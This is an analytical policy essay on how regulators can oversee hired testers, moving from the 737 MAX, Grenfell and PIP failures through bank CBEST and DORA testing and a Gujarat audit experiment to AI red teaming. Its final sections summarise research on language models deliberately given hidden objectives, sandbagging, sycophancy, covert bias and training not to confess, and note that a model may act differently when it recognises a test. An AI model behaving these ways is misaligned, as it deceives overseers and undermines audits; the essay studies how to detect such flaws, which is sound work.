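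For decades, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let manufacturers' staff do part of its certification work. The programme covered about 1,500 Boeing employees, and an FAA office of a few dozen people supervised them. Some of these employees, called authorised representatives, decided on the FAA's behalf whether parts of an aircraft met the agency's rules, while Boeing paid their salaries. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the US transport department's inspector general.

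The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal part of the tail to bring the nose down. In the first design, MCAS worked only at high speed, needed two kinds of sensor reading to activate, and could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees each time. A single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, could now trigger it.

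In October 2018 that sensor gave a false reading on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the plane hit the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way the following March, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but only some of its staff knew about the redesign, which made the system more powerful. The inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test personnel knew. Key certification engineers said they did not, and neither did the officials who decided how much training airline pilots would need. On 30 March 2016, a few hours after Boeing approved the redesign, its chief technical pilot asked those officials to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. They agreed, believing that it would operate only in rare conditions far outside normal flight. A September 2020 report by the majority staff of the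 House of Representatives transport committee treats this as a crucial moment.

Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials, though a jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022. Whatever the two men intended, other FAA staff were easy to reach and could have corrected the training officials' understanding of MCAS.

Boeing had a financial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous, since it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training. The committee found that in 2013 Boeing staff discussed presenting MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and more training. An authorised representative agreed with the plan. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds, but in 2012 a Boeing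 test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Several authorised representatives knew about the simulator result, but neither they nor anyone else at Boeing told the FAA.

In a 2016 Boeing survey obtained by the committee, 39 per cent of the authorised representatives who replied said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, which included the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that Boeing's documents never presented MCAS as one complete system. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work was adequate.

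Aerospace engineers were best placed to question the four-second assumption. But a generalist could have asked whether the system had changed since the FAA last reviewed it, and what would happen if the one sensor failed. The request to remove a safety feature from the manual should also have prompted someone to ask who else at the FAA had worked on that feature.

Specialists sometimes made bad decisions too. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed MCAS. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

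Congress kept delegation but changed its rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the engineers who act for it at the large aircraft makers and assign them advisers from its own staff. The engineers may speak to the FAA directly, and managers may not interfere with their work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems that can act without the pilot's command. Before delegating the finding that a critical new design is safe, the FAA must also review the assumptions about human reactions on which the design relies.

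An expert panel required by law concluded in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced the scope for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs. The FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years from June 2025. That September it let Boeing resume issuing final safety certificates for some individual 737 MAX and 787 planes, alternating weeks with the FAA's own inspectors. The FAA had taken that task away from Boeing for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. It said the arrangement would free inspectors to watch the production line, which is sensible if they spend the time there.

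### The walls tested for Grenfell Tower

A fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people on 14 June 2017. It spread up the outside of the building through insulation and cladding panels that contractors had added during a recent refurbishment. The public inquiry, led by the retired judge Sir Martin Moore-Bick, published its final report in September 2024. It found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold these products.

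The council's building control department had to check that the refurbishment met the building regulations, but it didn't run its own fire tests. Manufacturers paid the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a government laboratory until it was privatised in 1997, to run large fire tests. They also paid for certificates from the British Board of Agrément (BBA) and from LABC, an organisation that represents council building control departments. Architects, contractors and officials mostly saw summaries of the tests in the certificates and sales literature.

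Celotex made most of the tower's insulation, a plastic foam board sold as RS5000. A test wall containing the foam failed at BRE in early 2014. For the second test, Celotex added fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards at critical points, and the wall passed. BRE's report did not mention the boards, and the Inquiry concluded that BRE had been complicit in this. Celotex then advertised the foam as acceptable for buildings taller than 18 metres, and LABC issued a certificate that supported the claim.

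No one outside Celotex and BRE could easily have known about the extra boards. But even a pass without them would not have covered Grenfell, because the tested wall had cement-fibre outer panels and the tower had aluminium panels with a plastic core. In its data sheet, Celotex listed the parts of the tested wall and said the result applied only to them. An official could have compared that list with the building plans in a few minutes.

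Builders could rivet Arconic's Reynobond 55 PE aluminium panels flat to the wall or fold them into boxes called cassettes, the form used at Grenfell. In French tests from 2004 onwards, the cassettes burned much more fiercely than the riveted panels. Arconic did not give the 2004 cassette result to the BBA, whose 2008 certificate described both forms but gave them a single fire rating. The Inquiry found that Arconic deliberately concealed the danger from the market, but Arconic denies misleading anyone.

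A reader of the BBA certificate could have asked for the test of each form without knowing any chemistry. The BBA was in a better position to ask than a council official, since it was preparing the certificate and could have refused to issue it. The third company, Kingspan, made a small part of the insulation and had relied on an old test of a product it later changed. LABC's 2009 certificate wrongly treated Kingspan's foam as a material of limited combustibility. A Kingspan manager joked in an email about how little effort it had taken to persuade LABC.

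The government had its own warning in 2001, when panels with a polyethylene core burned violently in tests BRE ran for the responsible department. Officials kept the results confidential and did not tighten the guidance on cladding. If they had published the results, a council official might have been more suspicious of Reynobond despite its certificate.

In 2018 the government banned combustible materials from the outside walls of new residential buildings over 18 metres in England, and it later set up a Building Safety Regulator. For tall blocks, the ban largely replaced the need to judge test evidence with a simpler rule. The Inquiry wanted a single construction regulator to test and certify products itself. It also recommended that certificates include all the supporting test results and that manufacturers hand over a product's full testing history, including failures. In February 2025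 the government said it would create a single regulator, but argued that a body that both certified products and policed certification would have a conflict of interest. That objection is fair, but it does not apply to publishing the test results.

### Why disasters are a biased sample

Three disasters can't show how often outsourced assurance fails, because failures are investigated far more than successes. Investigators spent years on PIP because its implants ruptured, but medical devices that work don't prompt inquiries. Delegated certification also has a long record in American aviation. From February 2009 until January 2025, no US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. Delegated certification can take some of the credit, along with better pilot training and air traffic control.

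The cases don't show that public bodies would do better, either. The French agency inspected PIP in 2001 and accepted its explanations. The British government commissioned its own cladding test and then kept quiet about the result. A fair comparison would need failure rates for products that public staff tested and for similar products that private firms tested, which these cases don't provide.

The EU's joint assessments are better evidence because they were not limited to bodies linked to a disaster. They found major failures in about half the countries. These weaknesses in the bodies' work didn't necessarily lead to dangerous devices, but they suggest that TÜV was not the only certifier that had become complacent.

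A lack of disasters can also be misleading. PIP sold implants with the wrong gel for more than seven years before the agency acted, and the company might have continued if the implants had ruptured less often. A first year without reported incidents would be equally weak evidence that a bank's chatbot is safe, especially for harms that customers may never notice, such as bad debt advice.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

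In all three cases, the company under scrutiny decided much of what outsiders saw. It chose the certifier or employed the people who did the checking, and it knew about bad results that the authority didn't know about. The authority mostly received conclusions, like a certificate or a finding of compliance. The facts that contradicted those conclusions were often simple, such as a year without gel purchases, a larger tail movement, or a failed test of the cassettes.

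A bank's red-team report can go wrong in the same ways. The bank picks the testers and can leave a failed exercise out of the file. It also knows when testing will start, so it could switch on stricter filters for those two weeks and relax them afterwards, much as PIP's employees moved the gel. The model may also behave differently if it recognises the test. As with the foam and panels at Grenfell, testing one combination of a chatbot's parts is little guide to how another will perform.

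These cases differ from red teaming mainly because PIP and the cladding companies knew what they were hiding. The gel was in the factory and the failed tests were in the files, so an outsider with access to the right documents could have found them. With a bank's chatbot, the bank, the developer and the tester may all be unaware that a certain message makes it reveal an account balance. Demanding every invoice and earlier test would deter the bank from hiding a known flaw, but it wouldn't help anyone find an unknown one.

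The older industries also had firmer standards. PIP had named a particular gel in its file, so using another was plainly wrong. The British fire test had criteria for passing. Red teaming has no agreed pass mark, so a supervisor would find it harder to prove a tester negligent than it was to prove TÜV negligent in the French courts.

The bank supervisor's job is easier in some ways. Testing a chatbot again costs far less than building and burning another wall, and a tester with an ordinary customer account can do it without warning the bank. If the test reveals something serious, the bank can switch the chatbot off the same day. By contrast, thousands of women had operations to remove PIP's implants, and contractors are still taking dangerous cladding off British buildings. A bank supervisor can therefore approve a chatbot on weaker evidence, provided that someone keeps testing it and has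 the authority to turn it off. The case for accepting weaker evidence is much weaker for an AI system that diagnoses strokes, because a missed stroke may do permanent damage before anyone notices.

Medical AI will also depend on some of the same certifiers. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to keep medical devices fully within the AI Act, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz. The Act sets extra requirements for notified bodies that assess high-risk AI. The EU has already had to postpone its device rules because too few certifiers were available to apply them. Assessors who can judge an attack on a language model are even scarcer, so a strict demand for red teaming could cause another backlog.

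## How bank supervisors oversee hired attackers

A British supervisor unsure how to judge a chatbot's red team could start by asking colleagues, who have overseen hired attacks on banks since 2014. In a threat-led penetration test, a private firm attacks a company's live systems with permission, copying the attackers the company faces. The Bank of England and the FCA oversee these tests at the most important financial firms under a scheme called CBEST. CBEST is the closest precedent for AI red teaming because both rely on skilled people to search for weaknesses that nobody has described yet, and in both a failed attack may mean either that the defences are strong or that the team is weak. The supervisor's role in CBEST is very different, though, because it gets involved before the bank has hired anyone.

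### CBEST from the first letter to the last repair

According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the regulators regularly agree a list of firms to test. A firm can also volunteer, and the regulators can request a test after an incident to check that the firm has repaired the damage properly. The firm picks a small control group of senior staff to manage the exercise, and nobody else at the firm may know about it. If anyone else finds out, the group must tell the regulator immediately. Secrecy lets the testers see whether the firm's security staff would notice a real attack, and makes it harder for the firm to tighten its defences just for the test.

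The supervisor then names the services whose disruption could threaten the financial system or the bank itself, or cause intolerable harm to clients. The bank proposes a list of the computer systems that support each service and explains its choices. The supervisor and the bank agree on what the attackers will try to do to each system, such as steal its data, alter its records or shut it down.

The bank hires and pays the testers. It needs one provider to research the attackers it faces and another to carry out the attack, and the Bank of England must have accredited both. They must also belong to CREST, an industry body for security testers, and employ people who have passed its exams. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* comes with standard contract clauses, under which the bank must give the regulator any draft or final document it asks for. The testers must report the bank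 if they suspect that it has left weak systems out of the scope, tipped off its security staff, altered a report or pressed them for a better result. The contract can't forbid them to report the bank, but a tester that hopes for more work from it may hesitate to do so.

The research takes about ten weeks and produces two reports. The first describes what an attacker could learn about the bank, including anything its staff have accidentally leaked. The second describes the likely attackers and sets out scenarios based on real cases, with goals called "flags" for the testers to capture. The supervisor gets both reports at least a week before a three-hour workshop, and neither is final until the researchers have dealt with the supervisor's comments. If the researchers find a serious weakness, the bank can repair it at once but must tell the supervisor. The testers may then simulate the old weakness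 during the attack, so that they don't lose a route into the bank because it was found early.

Planning, carrying out and reviewing the attack takes about 14 weeks, or longer if the scope demands it. The testers work on the live systems unless there is a legal or ethical reason not to, and usually update the bank and the supervisor every week. Real attackers may have months to prepare, so testers who get stuck can ask for a "leg up", such as help getting past the bank's outer defences. Without this help, one strong defence could use up all their time and leave the weaker ones behind it untested. The supervisor must agree to the leg up, and the testers must record it.

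The testers generally deliver a draft report within two weeks of finishing. They also assess how well the bank detected and responded to the attack, and the bank can't vet that assessment before the supervisor sees it. At a review workshop, they explain how far they got in each scenario and what they might have achieved with more time. The bank then drafts a repair plan, revises it after hearing from the supervisor, and reports on its progress for six to twelve months or longer. CBEST "is not a pass/fail test", according to the guide. The exercise takes nine to twelve months on average, not counting the repairs.

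The supervisor attends many meetings but has limited formal authority. In the guide's table of responsibilities, it shares in accepting the scope and the repair plan, but the bank accepts the attack plan and the test report. The supervisor's copy of the report omits technical details, such as system names and network addresses, that would help an attacker who stole it. A specialist might want those details, but can question the testers every week while they work, which is probably better than reading a complete report afterwards.

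### What the attackers keep finding

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests in which the attackers used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. Each tactic may be only one step in a longer attack, so the number of complete attacks may be lower.

Many of the weaknesses are basic. Banks had left software without security updates. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and shared folders, and some accounts had far more access than their owners needed. Helpdesks gave callers access with little or no identity check. Once inside, attackers could often move between systems because the bank hadn't separated them well, and poorly tuned alarms failed to detect them. The testers most often imitated capable state hackers, organised criminals and malicious insiders, and their most common scenarios included an attack through a supplier.

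The same firms rated their own management of threat intelligence above their targets in every area. A bank can know a lot about its attackers and still store passwords in a spreadsheet, so this isn't a direct contradiction, but it is a reason to be careful with self-assessments. The FCA's review of AI in retail finance also favoured relying on them less.

The regulators "strongly encourage" firms to change testers between tests and say they will ask firms that don't to explain why. A new team may try something the last one didn't think of, and it has less reason to protect an old client relationship.

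These annual summaries also let the supervisor compare teams. If most CBEST teams find serious weaknesses and one finds nothing, the supervisor has good reason to ask about that team. A supervisor with a single chatbot report has nothing to compare it with. The FCA could begin to fill this gap by collecting banks' red-team reports and publishing the common weaknesses without naming the banks. It wouldn't need to rerun any of the tests.

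A commentator quoted in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* calls CBESTs "limited point in time assessments" and wants banks to combine them with automated testing and continuous monitoring. This is a fair criticism of any test run once every few years, and it applies more strongly to a chatbot whose model may change several times a year.

### Europe's version

TIBER-EU, which the European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks published in 2018, follows much the same stages. National authorities could choose whether to adopt it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, made threat-led tests compulsory for firms that the authorities select. The central banks then revised TIBER-EU so that tests that follow it would also satisfy DORA.

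| | CBEST | Tests under DORA |
|---|---|---|
| Which firms | Those the regulators ask, and volunteers | Those the authorities select, such as systemically important banks, large payment companies and clearing houses |
| How often | As the regulators decide | At least every three years, unless the authority changes the interval |
| Time for testing | About 14 weeks, including planning and review | At least 12 weeks for the attack alone |
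| Who attacks | Outside firms that the Bank of England has accredited | Outside firms, or the firm's own staff if the authority approves |
| Who pays | The tested firm | The tested firm |
| What follows | A repair plan | A repair plan and an official attestation |

DORA lets banks use internal testers, except for the large banks that the European Central Bank supervises directly. Internal testers already know the bank's systems, which outsiders may need weeks to learn, but they work for the managers whose defences they are attacking. The authority must therefore check that they have enough resources and no conflict of interest. An outside firm must still supply the threat intelligence and carry out at least every third test.

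The EU's detailed rules require an outside testing team to have a manager with at least five years of relevant experience, at least two more testers with two years each, and references from earlier work. A supervisor can check these requirements without understanding hacking. They set a minimum but are limited evidence of how good the team is, and equivalent rules for language models would be hard to meet today because few people have five years of experience attacking them.

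After the test, the attackers and the bank's defenders replay the main stages together so that the defenders learn what they missed. The authority then attests that the test followed the rules, not that the bank is secure. The attestation is meant to let authorities in other EU countries accept the result, so that a bank operating in several countries doesn't need a separate test in each. If the FCA told a bank that its chatbot had "passed" red teaming, it would be claiming more than European authorities claim about a far better established kind of test.

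### AI as a weapon and as a target

British financial regulators have begun to add AI to their cyber tests, mainly as a tool for attackers. A joint statement by the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury in May 2026 warned that the latest models could already do more than a skilled human hacker, faster and more cheaply. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026) describes work to add AI scenarios to several kinds of cyber and operational test, with more weight on attacks that hit many firms at once. The trade body UK Finance (2026) says the tests under consideration include CBEST and STAR-FS, a related scheme introduced in 2024 for a wider range of firms. The Bank will also include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 operational resilience stress test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

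The regulators have said less about attacks on the AI that banks use. The CBEST findings for 2025 mention AI as a source of exposure and as an aid to writing fraudulent emails, but list no weakness in a bank's own AI system. *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that the draft cyber guidance the regulators published in November 2026 explains existing rules and adds none. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), from the same month, comes a little closer. It counts the difficulty of aligning and controlling AI agents, which recent incidents have shown, among the developments that make operational risks more prominent.

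A CBEST test could already include a chatbot. If the chatbot can read account records, it may be one of the systems behind an important service, and testers could use it as a way in. But CBEST's goals concern whether data stay secret, records stay correct and services keep running. A chatbot could give a customer in arrears bad advice about repossession without failing on any of these counts. The scheme would cover the risk of a chatbot leaking account balances much better than it would cover the harms that the Consumer Duty is mainly about.

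### Ordering an expert review

When the FCA or the PRA already has doubts about a firm, it can also order a review by a skilled person, the outside expert mentioned earlier, under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. Usually the regulator sets the questions, the firm chooses an expert, the regulator approves the choice and the firm pays. Since 2013 the regulators have also been able to appoint the expert themselves and charge the firm. They keep a panel of approved companies, sorted by subject.

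FCA rules address some of the problems that weaken ordinary hired tests. The firm's contract with the expert must waive the expert's duty of confidentiality so that the expert can speak freely to the FCA. The FCA can also ask for working papers and any draft the firm has seen. If the firm persuaded the expert to call a serious weakness "moderate", the FCA could compare the draft with the final report.

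The FCA orders a few dozen of these reviews in a typical year, out of tens of thousands of firms, and the PRA orders fewer. A narrow review may cost tens of thousands of pounds and a large one several million. Firms complain that they pay for the reviews but have little control over the scope. Critics outside the industry worry that consultancies that get most of their income from banks will be too lenient with them. Some also object that regulators are handing over judgements they should make themselves.

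Reviews can also be slow, and their findings may not be published in full. In January 2014 the FCA announced a skilled-person review of how Royal Bank of Scotland's restructuring unit had treated struggling small businesses. The consultancy Promontory finished its report in September 2016 and found that the unit had treated many of them badly. The FCA published only a summary, and the Treasury Committee published the full report in February 2018. This was a huge review of old customer files, so it is a poor guide to how long a review of one chatbot would take. But even six months would be too slow if the bank kept the chatbot running and changed its model twice during the review.

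The usefulness of a chatbot review depends a lot on what the FCA asks the reviewer to do. If the FCA asked whether the bank's red teaming was "appropriate", an accounting firm could spend months reading committee minutes and conclude that the bank had followed its policy. The FCA would do better to ask for 500 new conversations about arrears, a list of the harmful answers, and an opinion on why the first team had missed them. Any bank examiner could suggest arrears as a subject, but it would take someone with technical training to decide whether 500 conversations were enough, or whether the chosen reviewer knew how to attack a language model.

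Ofcom has a matching power under section 104 of the Online Safety Act. It can make a provider appoint an expert whom Ofcom has nominated or approved, or it can appoint one itself, and the provider pays either way. It can use the power to investigate a possible breach or to understand the risk of one occurring. It must obtain an expert's report before it can order a service to use particular technology to find terrorist or child abuse material. An expert could red-team an image generator on a social network under this power, but Ofcom can't use it for a chatbot that the Act doesn't cover.

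The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives the Information Commissioner a new power to require technical reports. The company nominates an expert, but the commissioner can reject that choice and pick another. The report has to concern data protection, so the commissioner could order one if a chatbot revealed balances but not if it misquoted fees. William Malcolm of the commissioner's office told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the new powers would also let the office compel witnesses for the first time. The office could then ask the bank's staff why the red team never saw the connection to account records, which the report might not explain.

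### Would this work for chatbots?

The way CBEST works suggests that regulators need to be involved in the technical work, even when hired testers carry it out. Supervisors choose the services to be tested, comment on the scenarios, hear from the testers during the attack and follow the repairs. The regulators' teams include cyber specialists as well as ordinary supervisors, and the Bank of England had to know enough about security testing to accredit the testers. CBEST has always involved these specialists, so it isn't evidence of how a regulator would manage without them.

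The way bank supervisors oversee hired attackers suggests that a regulator can use a small number of specialists well. The specialists work on decisions that affect the whole test, such as whether the scenarios are realistic, rather than carrying out the attack or writing the report. They can also ask for more work before the testers finish. A bank supervisor who first sees a red-team report after a chatbot's launch has lost that chance. If the FCA had one AI specialist to spare, it might get more from sending that person to a planning meeting than from having them read three finished reports.

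Even with enough specialists, CBEST would be difficult to copy for AI. Its researchers can study criminal groups and foreign intelligence services that have attacked banks before. They describe each step of a planned attack using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used public catalogue of attackers' methods, so a supervisor can see which kinds of attack the plan leaves out. MITRE also publishes a catalogue for AI, called ATLAS, but methods of attacking language models change quickly and there is much less history of attacks on banks' chatbots. Focusing on attackers would also miss many of the harms a chatbot can cause, such as giving bad debt advice to a customer who asked an ordinary question.

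A conventional test also has clearer goals. The testers either reach the payment system or they don't, and a supervisor can understand that result without knowing how they got there. Some chatbot tests could work this way. For example, a tester could add a fake customer with a known balance to the records and try to make the chatbot reveal the balance. But there is no equally clear sign of failure when a chatbot's advice is slightly too optimistic about keeping a home, and no agreed number of conversations without a harmful answer after which the testers can stop. The supervisor and the bank would have to define harmful answers and set that number before the test, and they would probably disagree about both.

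A full CBEST for every chatbot would be impractical. The 2025 findings came from only 13 tests, and each typically took most of a year. A bank may have dozens of AI systems that deal with customers, and a supplier might replace the underlying model during a nine-month test. A full CBEST would make more sense for an AI agent that can move customers' money, provided the bank repeated the most important attacks after each major update. Less risky chatbots could have a shorter test, and the supervisor could comment on the plans for a sample of them.

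Several of CBEST's practices would still be useful in a shorter test. The bank could keep the dates from the staff who run the chatbot's filters, so that nobody tightens the filters just for the two weeks of testing. The model itself could still recognise a test, but this would remove the simpler way to cheat. Testers who can't get past a filter could have it switched off in a copy of the system, as a form of leg up, and report what they find behind it. They could also tell the supervisor directly what they would have tried with another month. The FCA's AI Live Testing scheme gives regulators some contact with firms during testing, but only with firms that volunteer.

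DORA also allows pooled testing, which may suit AI better than it suits ordinary banking software. If a test on a supplier's systems could harm the supplier's other customers, several financial firms can take part in a single test, with one of them in charge and the supplier hiring the outside testers. Many banks build chatbots on the same few language models, so twenty banks asking together, with their supervisor's support, might persuade a developer to let testers into its systems. Each bank would still have to test its own chatbot, because the pooled test would cover only the parts they share.

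## How to check the testers

The accreditation and exams that CBEST requires don't show a testing firm's detection rate. An authority can estimate that rate, without judging every report, by repeating some of the tester's work or by giving the tester a system whose flaws the authority already knows.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that such checks change testers' behaviour comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required many of its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the readings to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The board thought the reports so unreliable that it hardly used them, even though it recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15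 plants a year, and could strike off an auditor who filed a false report. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the board from 2009. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

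- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the readings showed.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

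Towards the end, the colleges also took measurements that the auditors weren't expecting at some plants under the old system. The auditors had reported 7 per cent of these plants over the legal limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found 59 per cent over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges'. An auditor who wants to please a client without attracting attention would choose a number in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

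The new system cut these false readings by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on better firms joining the scheme. Some false reporting continued, though. Under the new system, 39 per cent of the auditors' particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the colleges' readings at the same group of plants.

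Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 per cent according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network to which the experimenters belong. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the board reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for very large violations. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The size of the average fall is uncertain because a few plants under the old system had extreme readings. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimate dropped to 0.11 standard deviations.

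The researchers introduced the four parts as a package and had too few plants to test each one separately, so the study can't show how much each part contributed. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus and the checks helped. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just as the bonus began. But the researchers did not randomise the timing of the bonus, so something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked reported more accurately at plants under the old system. The parts also support each other. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor can take a generous fee and still make them up. If plants choose their own auditors, an auditor known for leniency can still win work, even with some checks.

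Duflo and colleagues put the total cost at roughly $1,300 per plant and the benefit from cleaner air and water at $7,300, but warn that both figures rest on strong assumptions. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software so that neither the auditors nor the board could choose who audited which plant. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment but leave the fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can also hire registered auditors to check their own compliance, and that experts think the scheme depends on the auditors' independence. The Gujarat experiment can't show whether random assignment would work nearly as well without the other changes made alongside it.

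The FCA could try something similar by keeping a panel of red teams, assigning them to banks at random, paying them from a levy on the industry, and having a second team repeat one test in five. If the repeats were as thorough as the originals, they would add about a fifth to the cost of testing. Randomly reassigning teams every year would waste effort, because a new team needs time to learn a bank's systems. The Gujarat researchers suggest longer assignments for work of this kind, such as financial audits.

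Repeat tests would be less conclusive for chatbots than for chimneys. The colleges used the same instruments in the same places as the auditors, so a large gap between their readings usually meant the auditor was wrong. But if a second red team also finds nothing, both teams may have missed the same flaw. Repeating the test is therefore a good way to catch testers who skipped the work, but it can easily miss those who did it honestly with outdated methods.

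### Planting flaws for testers to find

An authority that plants flaws in a test system knows in advance what a red team should find. If it builds a copy of the bank's chatbot with 20 known weaknesses and the team finds 14, the team's detection rate is 70 per cent. Because 20 flaws is a small sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 48 to 85 per cent. This range affects how much a supervisor can rely on a clean result from the team. If the supervisor initially thought a serious flaw was as likely as not, the chance of one after a clean result would be 13 per cent if the team's true detection rate were 85 per cent, and 34 per cent if it were 48 per cent.

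A second team that found only 10 of the 20 would have an interval of about 30 to 70 per cent, which overlaps a lot with the first team's. The authority would need more flaws to rank the two with confidence. If a team found 70 out of 100, the interval would narrow to 60 to 78 per cent. No realistic chatbot has 100 serious flaws, so the authority would have to spread them over several chatbots, or combine results from several years and accept that the team's staff and methods will have changed.

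Some of the copies should contain no planted flaw. Otherwise a team could score well by reporting everything that looked slightly odd, and a bank that hired it would spend weeks investigating false alarms.

A bank could plant many useful flaws in its chatbot without changing the language model. An engineer could give the chatbot access to an account record it shouldn't have, leave last year's overdraft fee in a policy document, or set a filter to ignore messages in Welsh. Bank examiners could use complaints and old enforcement cases to choose which harms the flaws should represent. The engineers should make these changes only in a copy of the service with invented customers, because a criminal might find a flaw in the live service before the testers did.

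AI researchers have mostly planted flaws in the model itself. In a blind exercise in 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective: exploiting errors in the scoring system that rewards a model during training. They asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three could study the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed had only black-box access. One failure is weak evidence, since that team might also have been less skilled or less lucky. But black-box access was also not enough in another 2025 exercise, in which Taylor and colleagues hid models that deliberately performed below their ability.

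Exercises like these need skilled people with time to take part, and nobody can be tested on the same model twice, because they already know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which can start afresh each time. They built 56 versions of one language model by planting each of 14 hidden behaviours in four ways. Some versions flattered every user, and others quietly favoured Russia in discussions of foreign policy. A bank would worry most about the versions that agreed with users who were wrong, because such a chatbot might confirm a customer's belief that missing a mortgage payment does no harm.

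The investigator questioned each version, then made ten guesses about what was wrong. The researchers counted a run as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58 per cent with the best tool. That tool used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the flawed model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format.

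Tools for looking inside the model did worse than the best black-box tools, which seems to conflict with the results of Marks and colleagues' exercise. This may be partly because an investigator also has to use its tools well. In two-thirds of the runs where the AI investigator had a simpler version of the text-continuation tool, it never used the tool. The investigator was also a small model by current standards, so better ones may get more out of the same access. A supervisor who reads that the bank's testers could switch off the chatbot's filters should still ask how often they did so.

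The method of planting strongly affected how many flaws were found. Averaged across the tools, the investigator found 51 per cent of the behaviours in the easiest group of models and 22 per cent in the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. The easiest models had learned their behaviour from documents that described it, while the hardest had learned from example conversations and then received tougher training not to confess. An authority could therefore make the same red team look more or less competent by changing how it planted the flaws. Scores are more useful for comparing teams that faced the same planted flaws than for estimating how many real weaknesses a team would find.

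### Why real flaws may be harder to find

Testers will probably find planted flaws more easily than real ones. Someone has to think of a flaw before planting it, and testers with a similar background may well think of it too. Training a flaw into a model can also leave traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that teaching a model one narrow behaviour changes its internal activity in ways researchers can read. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to audit for this reason than models whose bad behaviour emerged more diffusely.

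Suppose a team finds 70 per cent of planted flaws but only 35 per cent of real ones. Starting again from even odds, the chance of a serious flaw after a clean result would be 39 per cent, not the 23 per cent implied by the planted test. Nobody knows whether teams find real flaws half as often as planted ones. A supervisor would be safer treating the score from planted flaws as an upper limit on the share of real flaws the team finds.

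A medical example shows why a single discount may never work. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted three biases in a language model that answered medical questions. Some versions leaned towards diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, some towards aggressive treatment for young patients, and others towards low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor was best at finding the racial bias and worst at finding the age bias.

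The researchers also checked whether the flawed models had lost other abilities. Some that other teams had released could no longer hold a normal conversation, which might alone tip off a tester that something was wrong. But making the models more natural did not consistently make the biases harder to find. A tool that reads a model's internal activity picked up less gender bias in the versions that chatted most like the original, but more racial bias in the versions that kept more of their medical knowledge. Wang and colleagues recommend comparing each flawed model with the original on ordinary tasks before using it. The MHRA could ask for the same comparison if it wanted to test whether the assessors at its approved bodies could spot a biased diagnostic program.

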